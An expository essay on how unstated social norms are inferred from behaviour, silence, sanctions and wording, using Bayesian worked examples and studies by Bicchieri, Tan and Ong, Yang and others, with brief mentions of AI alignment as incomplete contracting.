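Bicchieri points out that almost every norm has accepted exceptions. For example, people should return a favour, but others will excuse someone who has since fallen on hard times. Nobody tries to list all the exceptions because circumstances can combine in too many ways. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no circumstances could affect whether a person may go to the front of a queue, such as whether they are ill, were there earlier, or only want to ask a question. These can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. Most combinations never occur, and people judge the ones that do by comparing them with familiar cases.

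Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. The parties can't foresee everything, writing it all down takes time and money, and a court couldn't verify some of it anyway. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker's contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but the worker would walk round it because they fill the gaps in the contract with what they know about how people ought to behave. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers can't specify rewards completely, just as employers can't write a complete contract.

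In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) cite that work when they describe norms as "frequently incompletely articulated". They add that groups classify almost every kind of behaviour as acceptable or not, and that permissions are norms just as prohibitions are. A full list of norms would therefore have to include everything people are free to do.

There is evidence that people leave gaps in their agreements even when a lot of money is at stake. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published interviews with businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin, who often planned an exchange only roughly and relied on shared standards if something went wrong. Some of them also thought that insisting on detailed terms would show a lack of trust. So people may omit some terms to be tactful, not only because including them would make the agreement too long.

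### Vagueness suits some of the parties

Bicchieri notes that people sometimes state norms in vague, general terms, and uses this to explain why behaviour varies when it is unclear which norm applies. Some people have a reason to keep norms vague, though she doesn't claim that anyone does so on purpose. The head of the office gets more than an hour of extra work a day from each team member without asking for it. If the head announced that everyone had to stay until ten to seven, somebody might ask about overtime.

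Vagueness can also protect insiders. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the political scientist Jo Freeman argued that women's groups without formal rules still had informal ones, which only a few members knew. Those members kept their influence as long as the rules stayed unwritten. But rules can keep outsiders out even when they are written down. Table manners set thirteenth-century noblemen apart even though authors in Italy, Germany and England put them in writing, recording what *The Rules We Live By* describes as a long-standing oral tradition.

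An unstated penalty may deter people more than a stated one. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation they offered is that the original contract mentioned no penalty, so parents had to guess how far they could go. Parents then learned from the fine that a small payment was the worst that would happen. Another is that the fine turned the teachers' patience into something parents could buy. The data fit both explanations, but leaving the penalty vague helps the centres only under the first.

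The weaker party can also benefit when an expectation goes unsaid. If nobody has stated a leaving time, someone on the office team who slips out at half past six hasn't disobeyed anyone.

### What an observer can conclude from silence

Silence is evidence that people accept a norm only if they would probably have spoken up had they rejected it. A newcomer might think it equally likely that most of the team accept staying late and that nearly all of them reject it, and then hear no complaints for two weeks. If most accept it, the probability of hearing no complaints might be 95 per cent. If nearly all reject it but can safely complain, the probability might be 10 per cent, and the newcomer's confidence that most accept it should rise from 50 to about 90 per cent. If complaining is dangerous, the probability of hearing no complaints when nearly all reject it might be 90 per cent, and the newcomer's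 confidence should rise only to about 51 per cent.

A rule that goes unstated because everyone knows it is probably secure, in the sense that members recognise it and count on one another to do so. But it can also be widely hated. People in the same office may leave a rule unstated because everyone knows it, and avoid criticising it because dissent is risky. An observer who correctly infers that everyone knows the rule may then wrongly conclude that everyone supports it.

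| Why nobody says it | What the silence indicates | What would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| People don't notice the expectation | They have not considered whether they support the rule | A breach surprises them, and they struggle to say what was wrong |
| Everyone is supposed to know | Members recognise the rule, which is probably secure | They state it at once and are surprised at the question |
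| Compliance is unremarkable | Nearly everyone complies, whatever they think of the rule | A single omission draws a reaction |
| Saying it would offend or spoil the practice | The subject is delicate, or the practice depends on leaving it unsaid | People hint at it, or explain it freely to an outsider |
| Dissent is costly | Very little; nearly everyone may reject the rule | Opinions change when nobody can trace them to a person |
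| No list could cover every case | Members may agree on ordinary cases and not on unusual ones | They answer "it depends", but can judge particular examples |
| Vagueness suits someone | Somebody gains from leaving the rule open | Those who gain avoid a clear answer, and others would welcome one |

Publishing a poll of people's private views can affect a norm very differently depending on why the norm goes unsaid. If an anonymous poll showed that nearly everybody in an office would rather leave at half past five, the practice of staying later might end within a week. A poll showing that nearly everybody approves of queuing would change nothing, because people already know that.

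Members of the same group may also stay silent for different reasons. The head of the office may never have noticed that the others wait. A colleague of twenty years may think the rule too obvious to mention, and the two most junior members may hate it but be afraid to say so. The newcomer would get the clearest statement of the rule from the long-serving colleague, but probably also the wrong idea of how many people support it.

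## Inferring a norm from behaviour and sanctions

A newcomer to an office where nobody states the rules can watch who stays, who leaves and how the others react. The newcomer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly each observation is evidence for or against a particular norm.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two reasons why all eight colleagues might stay until ten to seven, a social norm against leaving before the head or the seven o'clock train. The newcomer gives the norm a prior of 0.30 and the train 0.70. On any evening, everyone would stay with probability 0.8 if there is a norm and 0.7 if the train is the reason. (These numbers are all invented.) After one full room:

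- Norm: 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Train: 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49

The posterior for the norm is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33, so the full room has added only three percentage points.

Then a colleague leaves at six and the others give her cold looks. Those looks might have a probability of 0.5 under the norm but only 0.05 if people are just waiting for a train, which allows for the chance that they are cross with her about something else. The looks therefore raise the probability of the norm from 0.33 to about 0.83.

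The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 8 to 7 for the full room and 10 to 1 for the cold looks. It would take 18 full rooms to outweigh one round of cold looks, even if each evening were independent evidence. The evenings aren't independent, because a timetable that keeps people at their desks on Monday will keep them there on Tuesday too, so even a hundred evenings might not be enough. An early departure that nobody minds is also evidence. Its probability is 0.5 under the norm and 0.95 under the train explanation, so it would have lowered the newcomer's probability for the norm from 0.33 to about 0.20.

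The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for a norm | After one full room | After the cold looks as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

A newcomer who starts with a probability of 0.05 that there is a norm still thinks the train is the more likely explanation after seeing the cold looks, while one who starts at 0.80 was already confident of a norm before seeing them.

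The 0.83 also depends on the list of explanations being complete. Cold looks would be just as likely if each of the eight privately thought it wrong to go home before the head, so the looks can't distinguish a norm from private beliefs that happen to match. If the colleague who left at six had abandoned an urgent job that the others then had to finish, cold looks might have a probability of 0.4 even under the train explanation, and the posterior for the norm would be only 0.38.

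### Norms as shared constraints

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people reason in roughly this way. Their opening example is a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room to a return point. The person may like returning trays, or a norm may require it. They propose that people treat desires as individual and norms as constraints on everyone in the same setting, so observers can learn about a norm by watching several people.

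Some invented figures show how this works. The visitor thinks a norm is as likely as not, and gives each stranger a 30 per cent chance of wanting to return the tray anyway. The chance that a stranger returns it is:

| | Norm | No norm |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to return it | 95% | 80% |
| Doesn't want to | 70% | 10% |

When the visitor sees one stranger return a tray, the probability of a norm rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the probability that this stranger wanted to return it rises from 30 to 48 per cent. When a second stranger does the same, the probability of a norm rises to 86 per cent. The probability that the first stranger wanted to return the tray falls to 42 per cent, because a norm is now a more likely explanation for what the first stranger did.

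This works only because the strangers' desires are unrelated. In the office, one timetable may give all eight people the same reason to stay, so eight occupied desks are hardly better evidence of a norm than one. Tan and Ong's model includes no shared cause of behaviour other than the norm, so it would make the newcomer too confident that a norm exists.

Tan and Ong's model has an actor, who can follow or break a possible norm, and a judge, who sees a breach and can object or say nothing. In the fullest version, the norm affects both people's desires and also directly affects their actions. In a second version it affects only their actions, and in a third it works only by changing their desires. They also tried leaving out either norms or desires.

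Tan and Ong gave 200 American participants two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants estimated the probabilities used in the models, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm. Others said what they would conclude from Bailey's and Casey's actions, and Tan and Ong compared these conclusions with the models' predictions.

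On average, participants thought a norm less likely after the breach and more likely again once the onlooker objected. The correlations between predictions and judgements were:

| Version of the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm works only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| No norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
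| No desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong prefer the fullest version. Their best argument for it is that participants said a norm would change what people wanted, and would also change what they did regardless of what they wanted, which contradicts the two simpler versions. The correlations in the table are weaker support. For trays, the fullest version came last of the three and did no better than a model with no norm. Each correlation also seems to cover only about eight average judgements, and a high value is easy to get with so few points.

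Many participants were also certain that the norm existed before anyone in the story acted, which made it hard to detect an effect of seeing someone comply. Suppose a participant initially gives the norm a 0.90 probability of existing, and the chance of a returned tray is 0.8 with the norm and 0.4 without it. Seeing Bailey return the tray raises the probability of the norm to only 0.95, while seeing Bailey leave it lowers the probability to 0.75. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms are.

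The questions also gave these participants the possible norm in words, whereas the office newcomer has to think of "nobody leaves before the head" without a prompt. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) addresses the larger problem of inferring a whole system of rules, in games where each move changes the situation the players face next.

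### What else people could have done

The full room was weak evidence because people waiting for a train had nothing better to do. Once the railway adds a train at six, the probability of a full room might be only 0.1 if people were staying because of the later train, and seeing a full room on one evening would raise the newcomer's estimate from 0.30 to about 0.77. So conduct can be nearly as informative as a cold look when people could easily have acted differently.

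Psychologists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning. The observer assumes that people weigh the benefits of an action against its costs, and works backwards from what they chose. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added social costs to the calculation. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob share a burrito by taking bites from it in turn. The cost of an action is the physical effort it takes plus the discomfort it causes, where

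discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 8, and γ is 1. Two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.25 would feel a discomfort of 6, and two close friends at 0.875 would feel 1. They could avoid this discomfort by fetching a knife, which takes 2 units of effort if there is one on the counter and 6 if the nearest is at another food truck. The friends will bite either way. The colleagues will use a knife that is on the counter, but if the nearest is at the other truck, they won't much care whether they fetch it or bite. Biting is therefore strong evidence of friendship when a clean knife is within reach, but weak evidence when it isn't.

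Chen and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,554 participants read short stories and gave their opinions before and after learning what a pair had done. Participants thought a pair were closer after learning that they had shared a burrito bite by bite, but the effect was smaller if the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The full model's predictions correlated with the average changes in opinion at about 0.99. A simpler model, which treated the act as a fixed sign of intimacy, predicted the direction of these changes but not the effects of hunger or the knife's availability. Stories about hairbrushes, sleeping bags and painful confidences gave similar results.

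These participants used a norm they already knew, that colleagues don't usually bite from the same burrito, to infer a relationship. Chen and colleagues built that knowledge into the model. A visitor to a foreign country may instead know that two people are colleagues but not what colleagues may do. The same reasoning should help the visitor infer the norm. If colleagues pass a burrito back and forth when they could have cut it with a clean knife, there is probably no rule against sharing it that way. But the experiments didn't test this, and a visitor often doesn't know what other options people had. For example, someone who hasn't heard about the six o'clock train will learn much less from the full room.

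### Narrow rules and counted exceptions

Other accounts focus more on the pattern of examples than on people's motives. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people acquire moral rules by reasoning sensibly from limited examples. He relies on the size principle, under which a learner should prefer the narrower of two rules that both fit the examples, and more strongly as the number of examples grows.

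Suppose a newcomer hears four people reproached in the office kitchen, each for leaving a dirty cup. The rule might be "don't leave your dirty cup" or "don't let dirty cups stand", which also forbids walking past somebody else's. If walking past makes up half of all breaches of the broader rule, and people reproach breaches at random, the chance that all four reproaches would be about the person's own cup is 1/16 under the broader rule and 1 under the narrower one. If the newcomer initially thought the two rules equally likely, the narrower rule has a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, after the four reproaches. Tan and Ong cite earlier work by Nichols and colleagues that uses similar reasoning to explain why people tend to learn rules about acts more readily than rules about outcomes.

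The calculation assumes that people notice both kinds of breach equally often. Leaving a cup is easier to catch than ignoring one, so the four reproaches could be quite likely under the broader rule too.

A learner could also count exceptions without estimating any probabilities. The linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle to explain how children decide that a pattern in their language is a rule, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense. If a rule could apply to N cases, the learner accepts it only if the number of exceptions, e, is small enough:

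e ≤ N / ln N

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The limit grows more slowly than N, so a learner with more examples tolerates a smaller share of exceptions.

| Cases (N) | N / ln N | Exceptions allowed | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 | 3 | 38% |
| 12 | 4.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 21 | 21% |

In 2026, Yang, Douglas Guilbeault and Spencer Caplan applied the Tolerance Principle to social conventions. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can't Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes their main evidence, a game in which groups of 24, 48 or 96 people saw a picture of a face and earned a reward for giving it the same name as another player. They couldn't confer, but groups of every size settled on one name within 20 to 30 rounds. Under the principle, a player who remembers twelve encounters should keep trying names until one of them accounts for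 at least eight, and then stick to it. According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, a summary of their paper, the principle predicted 87.9 per cent of choices once players had twelve encounters to remember. A model in which players copy the last name that succeeded predicted 81.1 per cent, and one in which they choose the most common name predicted 75.2 per cent.

The formula may also help explain how a minority can overturn a convention. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (2024) recounts a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues with 194 people in ten groups. Once a group had agreed on a name, planted players began to insist on another. Very few people switched when the planted players made up less than 25 per cent of the group, but 72 per cent switched when the planted players made up 25 per cent or more. If a player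 remembers twelve random encounters, five with dissenters are enough to break the rule. At any given time, this happens to about one player in 230 when 10 per cent of the group are dissenters, and to about one in six when 25 per cent are. Those players may then start using other names, which adds to the dissent. This rough calculation gives a steep rise but no sharp boundary at 25 per cent.

Researchers who study language still dispute the formula. *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports an experiment in which one group learned eight words, four with each of two suffixes, and another learned twelve, four with one suffix and eight with the other. The learners' behaviour didn't match the formula's prediction that only the suffix on eight words would become a rule.

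Even if the formula is right about conventions, the office newcomer can't identify a norm from a threshold alone. Eight people who stay late every evening meet the threshold whether they are obeying a norm or waiting for a train. Players in the naming game had no reason to ask why others chose a name, because they only had to match one another. The threshold predicted the names players chose better than a Bayesian learner did, but this doesn't conflict with Tan and Ong's results, because a person can gradually become more confident of a rule and still change their behaviour all at once.

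### From what is common to what people approve of

When a behaviour is common, people often infer that others approve of it. A 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, cited by Tan and Ong, found that three-year-olds can infer a norm from seeing one person do something once. In 2017, Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two invented groups, each with its own harmless habits, such as eating a particular kind of berry. Children, especially younger ones, tended to disapprove of a member who followed the other group's habit, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

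A common practice is good evidence that people tolerate it. If the team thought it shameful to stay late, most of them wouldn't do it in full view of one another. But the newcomer can't infer from this whether it is acceptable to leave, because nobody has left. Similarly, if everyone in an office drinks coffee at eleven, we can conclude that coffee is allowed, but not that the first person to make tea will be in trouble.

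Inferring a norm from a common practice is safer when the practice is a nuisance and people gain nothing from it themselves. Hardly anyone enjoys carrying a tray back across a cafeteria, so if everyone does it, a visitor can reasonably suspect that they feel obliged to. The visitor may still be wrong if people return the trays to recover a deposit.

### Acts that nobody performs

When a norm prohibits an act, there may be no conduct to observe. Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that an observer who doesn't know people's beliefs and expectations can't tell whether they avoid an act because of a norm or for some other reason. The absence of an act can still be evidence of a norm, but how much an observer can learn from it depends on how often people would do the act without the norm.

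Suppose the newcomer gives a rule against whistling in the office a prior probability of 0.20, and thinks that without the rule somebody would whistle on one day in ten. The probability of 20 days without whistling would then be about 0.12 if there were no rule. If the rule would prevent all whistling, observing those 20 days raises its probability to 0.67. The newcomer might give the same prior to a rule against standing on the desks. But without that rule, somebody would stand on a desk perhaps one day in a thousand, so the probability of 20 days without anyone doing so would be 0.98. Observing those 20 days therefore leaves the probability of the rule at about 0.20.

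Seeing someone start to whistle and stop, or pack a bag at half past five, glance at the head's door and sit down again, would be more informative. But such moments may be rarest where the norm is strongest. The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of responding to academic criticism with a fistfight. We could infer a norm from the fact that nobody does this, but when a norm has a strong hold on people, the option doesn't occur to them. They then show no sign of resisting it and are unlikely to warn a newcomer about it.

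Learners also have to decide whether acts they have no evidence about are allowed. In 2017, Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols reported that people who had learned only prohibitions tended to assume that a new act was allowed, while people who had learned only permissions tended to assume that it wasn't. A newcomer who has heard only "you can take lunch at one" and "you can work from home on Fridays" may therefore expect a stricter office than one who has heard only "don't use the boss's mug".

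### Reactions that don't name the rule

A cold look suggests that somebody has broken a rule, but it rarely shows which one. A colleague who gets one after leaving at six may have offended by going before the head, or by not saying goodnight. Wynn and colleagues point out that people usually sanction one another with silence, avoidance or exclusion, and that online communities often remove or ignore a contribution without explanation.

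The newcomer can separate these explanations by comparing several departures:

| Evening | Leaves before the head | Says goodnight | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | No | Cold looks |
| Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Cold looks |
| Wednesday | No | No | None |

Suppose a newcomer to a workplace sees someone get cold looks on Monday for leaving early without saying goodnight. Either the early departure or the missing goodnight could explain the reaction. On Tuesday, someone says goodnight but still gets cold looks for leaving early. On Wednesday, someone leaves at the usual time without saying goodnight, and nobody minds. This suggests that the norm is against leaving early, but the newcomer was lucky to see all three cases. If people who leave early never say goodnight, the two possible offences always occur together, and no number of cold looks will show which one matters. The status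 of the person leaving could also make a difference, since people who glare at a trainee may say nothing to a senior colleague.

Some groups hardly sanction anyone. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a norm that people follow for reasons other than fear of one another's reactions. An observer who waited for someone to punish a breach could miss such a norm. In the office example, people would react to an early departure half the time if there were a norm against it, so the lack of a reaction lowered the probability of a norm from 0.33 to 0.20. In a group that reacts to only 5 per cent of breaches, the probability of no reaction is 0.95 with or without a norm, so the newcomer's estimate should stay at 0.33.

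Relying on sanctions is also difficult because the better people follow a norm, the fewer breaches there are to react to. A newcomer could leave early on purpose to see how others react, but would then get the cold looks themselves.

### What the wording adds

When a colleague does say something, the newcomer has to interpret it. "People usually stay until she goes" describes conduct. "Most of us think you should stay" reports a normative expectation. "You should stay" might express only the speaker's own view, or it might be friendly advice on how to get promoted.

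Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), in *Language matters*, observe that earlier studies used expressions such as "should", "appropriate" and "approved" interchangeably. In two studies with 2,903 participants in total, they found that compliance depended on which expression a message contained and how it was used. Two experiments that seem to convey the same normative expectation may therefore convey different ones. The wording matters to newcomers too, because "it's appropriate to stay" allows that leaving is equally appropriate, while "you should stay" doesn't.

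In a review published the same year, *How language framing shapes the perception of social norms*, Kuang and Bicchieri identify five ways wording can affect the norm people perceive. Wording can redirect their attention, lead them to draw inferences from the context, change what they compare a behaviour with, affect how much they trust the speaker, or arouse an emotion.

A message can undermine the norm it promotes because of what people infer from it. Suppose the newcomer finds a notice on the office door that reads "Please do not leave before seven". Somebody evidently wants people to stay, but nobody would have bothered to put up the notice if everyone already did, so it is also evidence that some people leave earlier. The notice strengthens the newcomer's normative expectation but weakens the empirical one, and on Bicchieri's definition people need both before they prefer to follow the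 rule.

### Children and pointless actions

Children copy even actions that have no visible effect, which lets them learn customs such as bowing and clinking glasses. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, three- and four-year-olds watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, then imitated even the steps that plainly did nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Adults do it too, but chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out the steps they recognise as irrelevant.

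Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy such steps because they infer that the steps are norms, and copy them less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks. Language models, by contrast, copied almost anything in their tests. Supporting this account of children, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that preschoolers copied pointless actions selectively and took material losses into account. This seems similar to the reasoning in the office example. An odd action could be necessary, customary or just a whim, and a child who can rule out necessity should give more weight to the other two explanations.

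Age differences also count against the idea that children copy unnecessary actions simply because they misunderstand how things work. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, so that the unnecessary actions would be easy to recognise. The older children copied more of these actions than the younger ones, and copied most when they watched a live demonstrator instead of a video. They also copied more when the demonstrator didn't make eye contact, which is hard to reconcile with the view that children copy because they take eye contact as a sign that an adult is teaching them something.

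Other evidence suggests that people copy actions before they reason about them. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports that children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied irrelevant actions at high rates, without any social interaction with the person they were copying. It describes this as consistent with indiscriminate copying, in which people reproduce everything and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. Both accounts may be partly right. In the puzzle-box research on dual processes, children imitated kind and unkind models equally at first, and preferred the kind ones only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

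When a child copies a pointless step, an observer can't tell whether the child has inferred a norm. The child's reaction when somebody else leaves the step out is more revealing. In 2012, Ben Kenward reported that preschoolers who had learned an unnecessary action protested when a puppet omitted it. If they had copied the action only out of habit, they would probably have had no reason to object.

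### What a newcomer can learn from arbitrary rules

A newcomer shouldn't dismiss a possible norm just because it seems pointless. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, however arbitrary. They use the term "silly rules" for norms that don't affect anyone's material welfare but that people enforce vigorously. A newcomer should therefore give a rule about shoe colour a higher prior than its usefulness would suggest.

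Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that silly rules, such as dress codes, can be useful. People thinking of joining a group want to know whether its members enforce the important rules, such as the one against theft. But thefts are rare, so a newcomer may wait a long time to find out what happens to a thief. People break dress codes far more often, and with little harm. If a group enforces its dress code, newcomers can see within a few weeks that its members do enforce rules. In the paper's simulations, silly rules made groups more robust when members began to doubt that others would enforce the rules.

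Suppose there are equal numbers of strict groups, which react to 80 per cent of breaches of any norm, and lax groups, which react to 20 per cent. A newcomer sees two breaches of the dress code, and somebody objects both times. The probability that the group is strict rises from 50 to 94 per cent, and a strict group will probably react to theft too.

The weak point of this inference is the assumption that a group enforces all its rules about equally. If groups that ignore theft still react to half of all dress-code breaches, the same two objections raise the probability that this group punishes theft to only 72 per cent. People in an office who comment on brown shoes may tolerate false expense claims, and a newcomer who has seen only the comments about shoes cannot tell whether they do.

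## Telling a shared expectation from a privately held value

A newcomer can correctly infer that an office has a norm against leaving before the boss without knowing whether anyone there admires long hours. People can follow a norm they dislike, so cold looks at someone who leaves early are evidence of what colleagues expect of one another, not of what they value. To learn what they value, an observer has to find out why they conform, what would make them stop, or what they say about the norm when they have no reason to pretend.

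### Four players and a forced choice

*The Rules We Live By* compares four kinds of people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, for money. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A selfish person, in the narrow sense Bicchieri uses here, cares only about their own money. A pure altruist wants only what the other player wants, at whatever cost. A benevolent person cares about both players' welfare and feels good about returning cooperation. A norm follower wants to do what the rule requires, provided they have the right expectations. They rank the outcomes differently:

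| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Second | Best | Worst | Third |
| Altruist | Second | Worst | Best | Third |
| Benevolent | Best | Worst | Third | Second |
| Norm follower | Best | Third | Worst | Second |

The altruist's ranking assumes that the other player is selfish, so it simply copies that player's wishes.

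The altruist, the benevolent person and the norm follower will all cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate, so one friendly move doesn't tell them apart. Bicchieri suggests telling the player that the other has already defected, in which case an altruist should cooperate anyway. In her other test, the other player must do the opposite, so the player has to exploit or be exploited. Her rankings imply these choices:

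| | Expects the other to cooperate | Knows the other has defected | The other must do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Defects | Exploits |
| Altruist | Cooperates | Cooperates | Accepts being exploited |
| Benevolent | Cooperates | Defects | Accepts being exploited |
| Norm follower | Cooperates | Defects | Exploits |

Bicchieri thinks there are very few pure altruists, so the forced choice is mainly useful for telling benevolent people from norm followers. It removes mutual cooperation, which both groups like best, and leaves two outcomes that they rank in opposite orders.

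She adds that a norm follower may hesitate if the other player would suffer badly. One person can also be both benevolent and a norm follower, for instance by being benevolent towards friends and relying on norms with strangers.

Her utility function reveals a further difficulty. In this game, defecting lowers a cooperator's payoff by 3, and the formula subtracts 3k from both players' utility for the breach, where k is norm sensitivity. Exploiting is then worth 4 − 3k and being exploited −3k, so exploiting is better by 4 however much the player cares about the norm. But suppose a player minds only their own breaches. Being exploited is then worth 0, and they prefer it to exploiting once k is above 4/3. This player cares about not breaching the norm themselves, not about the other's welfare, yet they would look benevolent in the forced choice.

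Bicchieri argues that predicting what people will do next requires knowing why they take others into account, which their choices alone don't explain. Benevolence towards people we know should be fairly stable, whereas cooperation with strangers should vary with what we expect of them. She is replying to the many economists who would say that these motives don't matter, since they use "preference" only to describe what people choose.

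Even a perfect version of the forced choice would show only whether someone cares about the other player. A person who exploits the other player may still believe that people ought to return cooperation, so we have to ask people what they think of the rule.

### Asking about opinions and expectations separately

Bicchieri's way of measuring norms keeps apart the beliefs that a single question such as "is it normal to stay late here?" would run together. In the office, an investigator could proceed like this:

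1. *Personal normative belief.* Ask each person, in private, whether they think people ought to stay until the head leaves.
2. *Empirical expectation.* Ask how many of the other seven will still be there at half past six next Tuesday.
3. *Normative expectation.* Ask how many of the other seven said in step 1 that people ought to stay, and pay for an accurate guess.
4. *Conditional preference.* Ask what the person would do if the others began to leave earlier, and what they would do if the others no longer thought people ought to stay.

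Steps 1 and 3 follow Bicchieri and Xiao's method. Suppose two of the eight say people ought to stay, but on average each person guesses that six of the other seven said so. The normative expectation is then strong but mistaken. If the average guess were one or two, the investigator should look for another reason why everyone stays.

Step 4 is necessary because people can give identical answers to the earlier questions and still differ in what would change their conduct. The following four colleagues all stay late:

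| | Thinks people ought to stay | Expects the others to stay | Believes most others think one ought to | If the others left early | If the others no longer thought one ought to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devotee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays | Stays |
| Conditional supporter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Reluctant conformist | No | Yes | Yes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Train passenger | No | Yes | No | Stays | Stays |

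The conditional supporter and the reluctant conformist follow the same social norm, but only the supporter approves of it. The devotee shares the supporter's opinion but would continue even if everyone else stopped. An investigator who asked only for opinions would wrongly expect the supporter to continue too.

Hypothetical questions are the weakest part of the procedure, because people may never have considered the case and are often wrong about what influences them. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by actually changing what participants expect. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that they can't readily do this in the field, where they must rely mostly on questionnaires.

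The investigator also has to ask about the people whose views influence the behaviour. Bicchieri and Dimant report that researchers studying sanitation in India were surprised to find that the reference group for sanitation decisions included family and close friends but not neighbours. A survey of beliefs about neighbours could have found badly mistaken beliefs that had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

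A single practice may also have more than one explanation. The same review describes work by David Henderson and Peter Graham on handwashing. Many people wash their hands to protect their own health and would do so whatever others did. People who are already ill or immune gain little from it themselves and may wash because others expect it. A village where everyone washes could contain both groups, so a good survey would report how many people each explanation fits.

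### Paying people to match one another

Economists often measure norms with coordination games. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber describe a situation to participants and ask them to rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. Participants earn money if their rating matches the one others give most often, so they do best by giving the rating they expect to be most common.

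Suppose participants win $5 for matching the answer most people give, and one participant privately thinks it perfectly appropriate to leave the office at half past five. They believe there is a 70 per cent chance that most people will choose "somewhat inappropriate" and a 10 per cent chance that most will share their own view. Answering "somewhat inappropriate" is then worth $3.50 on average, while giving their own view is worth 50 cents.

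The method has predicted behaviour well. Krupka and Weber compared a standard dictator game with a "bully" version, in which the starting amounts let the dictator take money as well as give it. Participants rated the actions in the two games differently, even though the possible final divisions were the same. Concern for these ratings and concern for money together predicted how dictators' behaviour changed across several versions of the game, and the importance of each was fairly constant across experiments.

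Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. The ratings didn't depend on the role, which is reassuring because people tend to favour rules that suit them. However, raters in every role were paid to hit the same target, so the result doesn't show that dictators and recipients privately agree about what is fair.

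The payment also hides people's values. If all eight people in the office detest staying late but each believes the others approve, they will all rate leaving early as inappropriate and collect the prize. Eight people who sincerely approve of staying late would give the same ratings. An earlier version of *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* starts from the idea that norms reflect a social consensus about what is appropriate, but among the eight who detest staying late, the only consensus is about what others will answer.

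People may also match on something other than the informal norm. If the staff handbook says the day ends at half past five, a participant might rate leaving then "very appropriate" because the handbook makes that the obvious answer. The ratings also measure only appropriateness, so they don't show how many people actually stay later or what would make them stop.

Bicchieri's procedure can detect a gap between private opinions and beliefs about them, but it depends on honest answers to the unpaid first question. Krupka and Weber's procedure doesn't require anyone to reveal an unpopular opinion, so it may be safer in a group where people fear exposure. An investigator who used both could compare the matched ratings with anonymous private opinions, and a sharp difference between them would be grounds to suspect pluralistic ignorance.

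### How a whole group can misread itself

The fifth chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society*, *Informational Cascades and Unpopular Norms*, is about norms that most of their followers dislike. She argues that pluralistic ignorance arises when people compare themselves with others whose behavior they can see but who don't speak frankly. Everyone behaves alike, but each person attributes their own behavior to social pressure and everyone else's to conviction.

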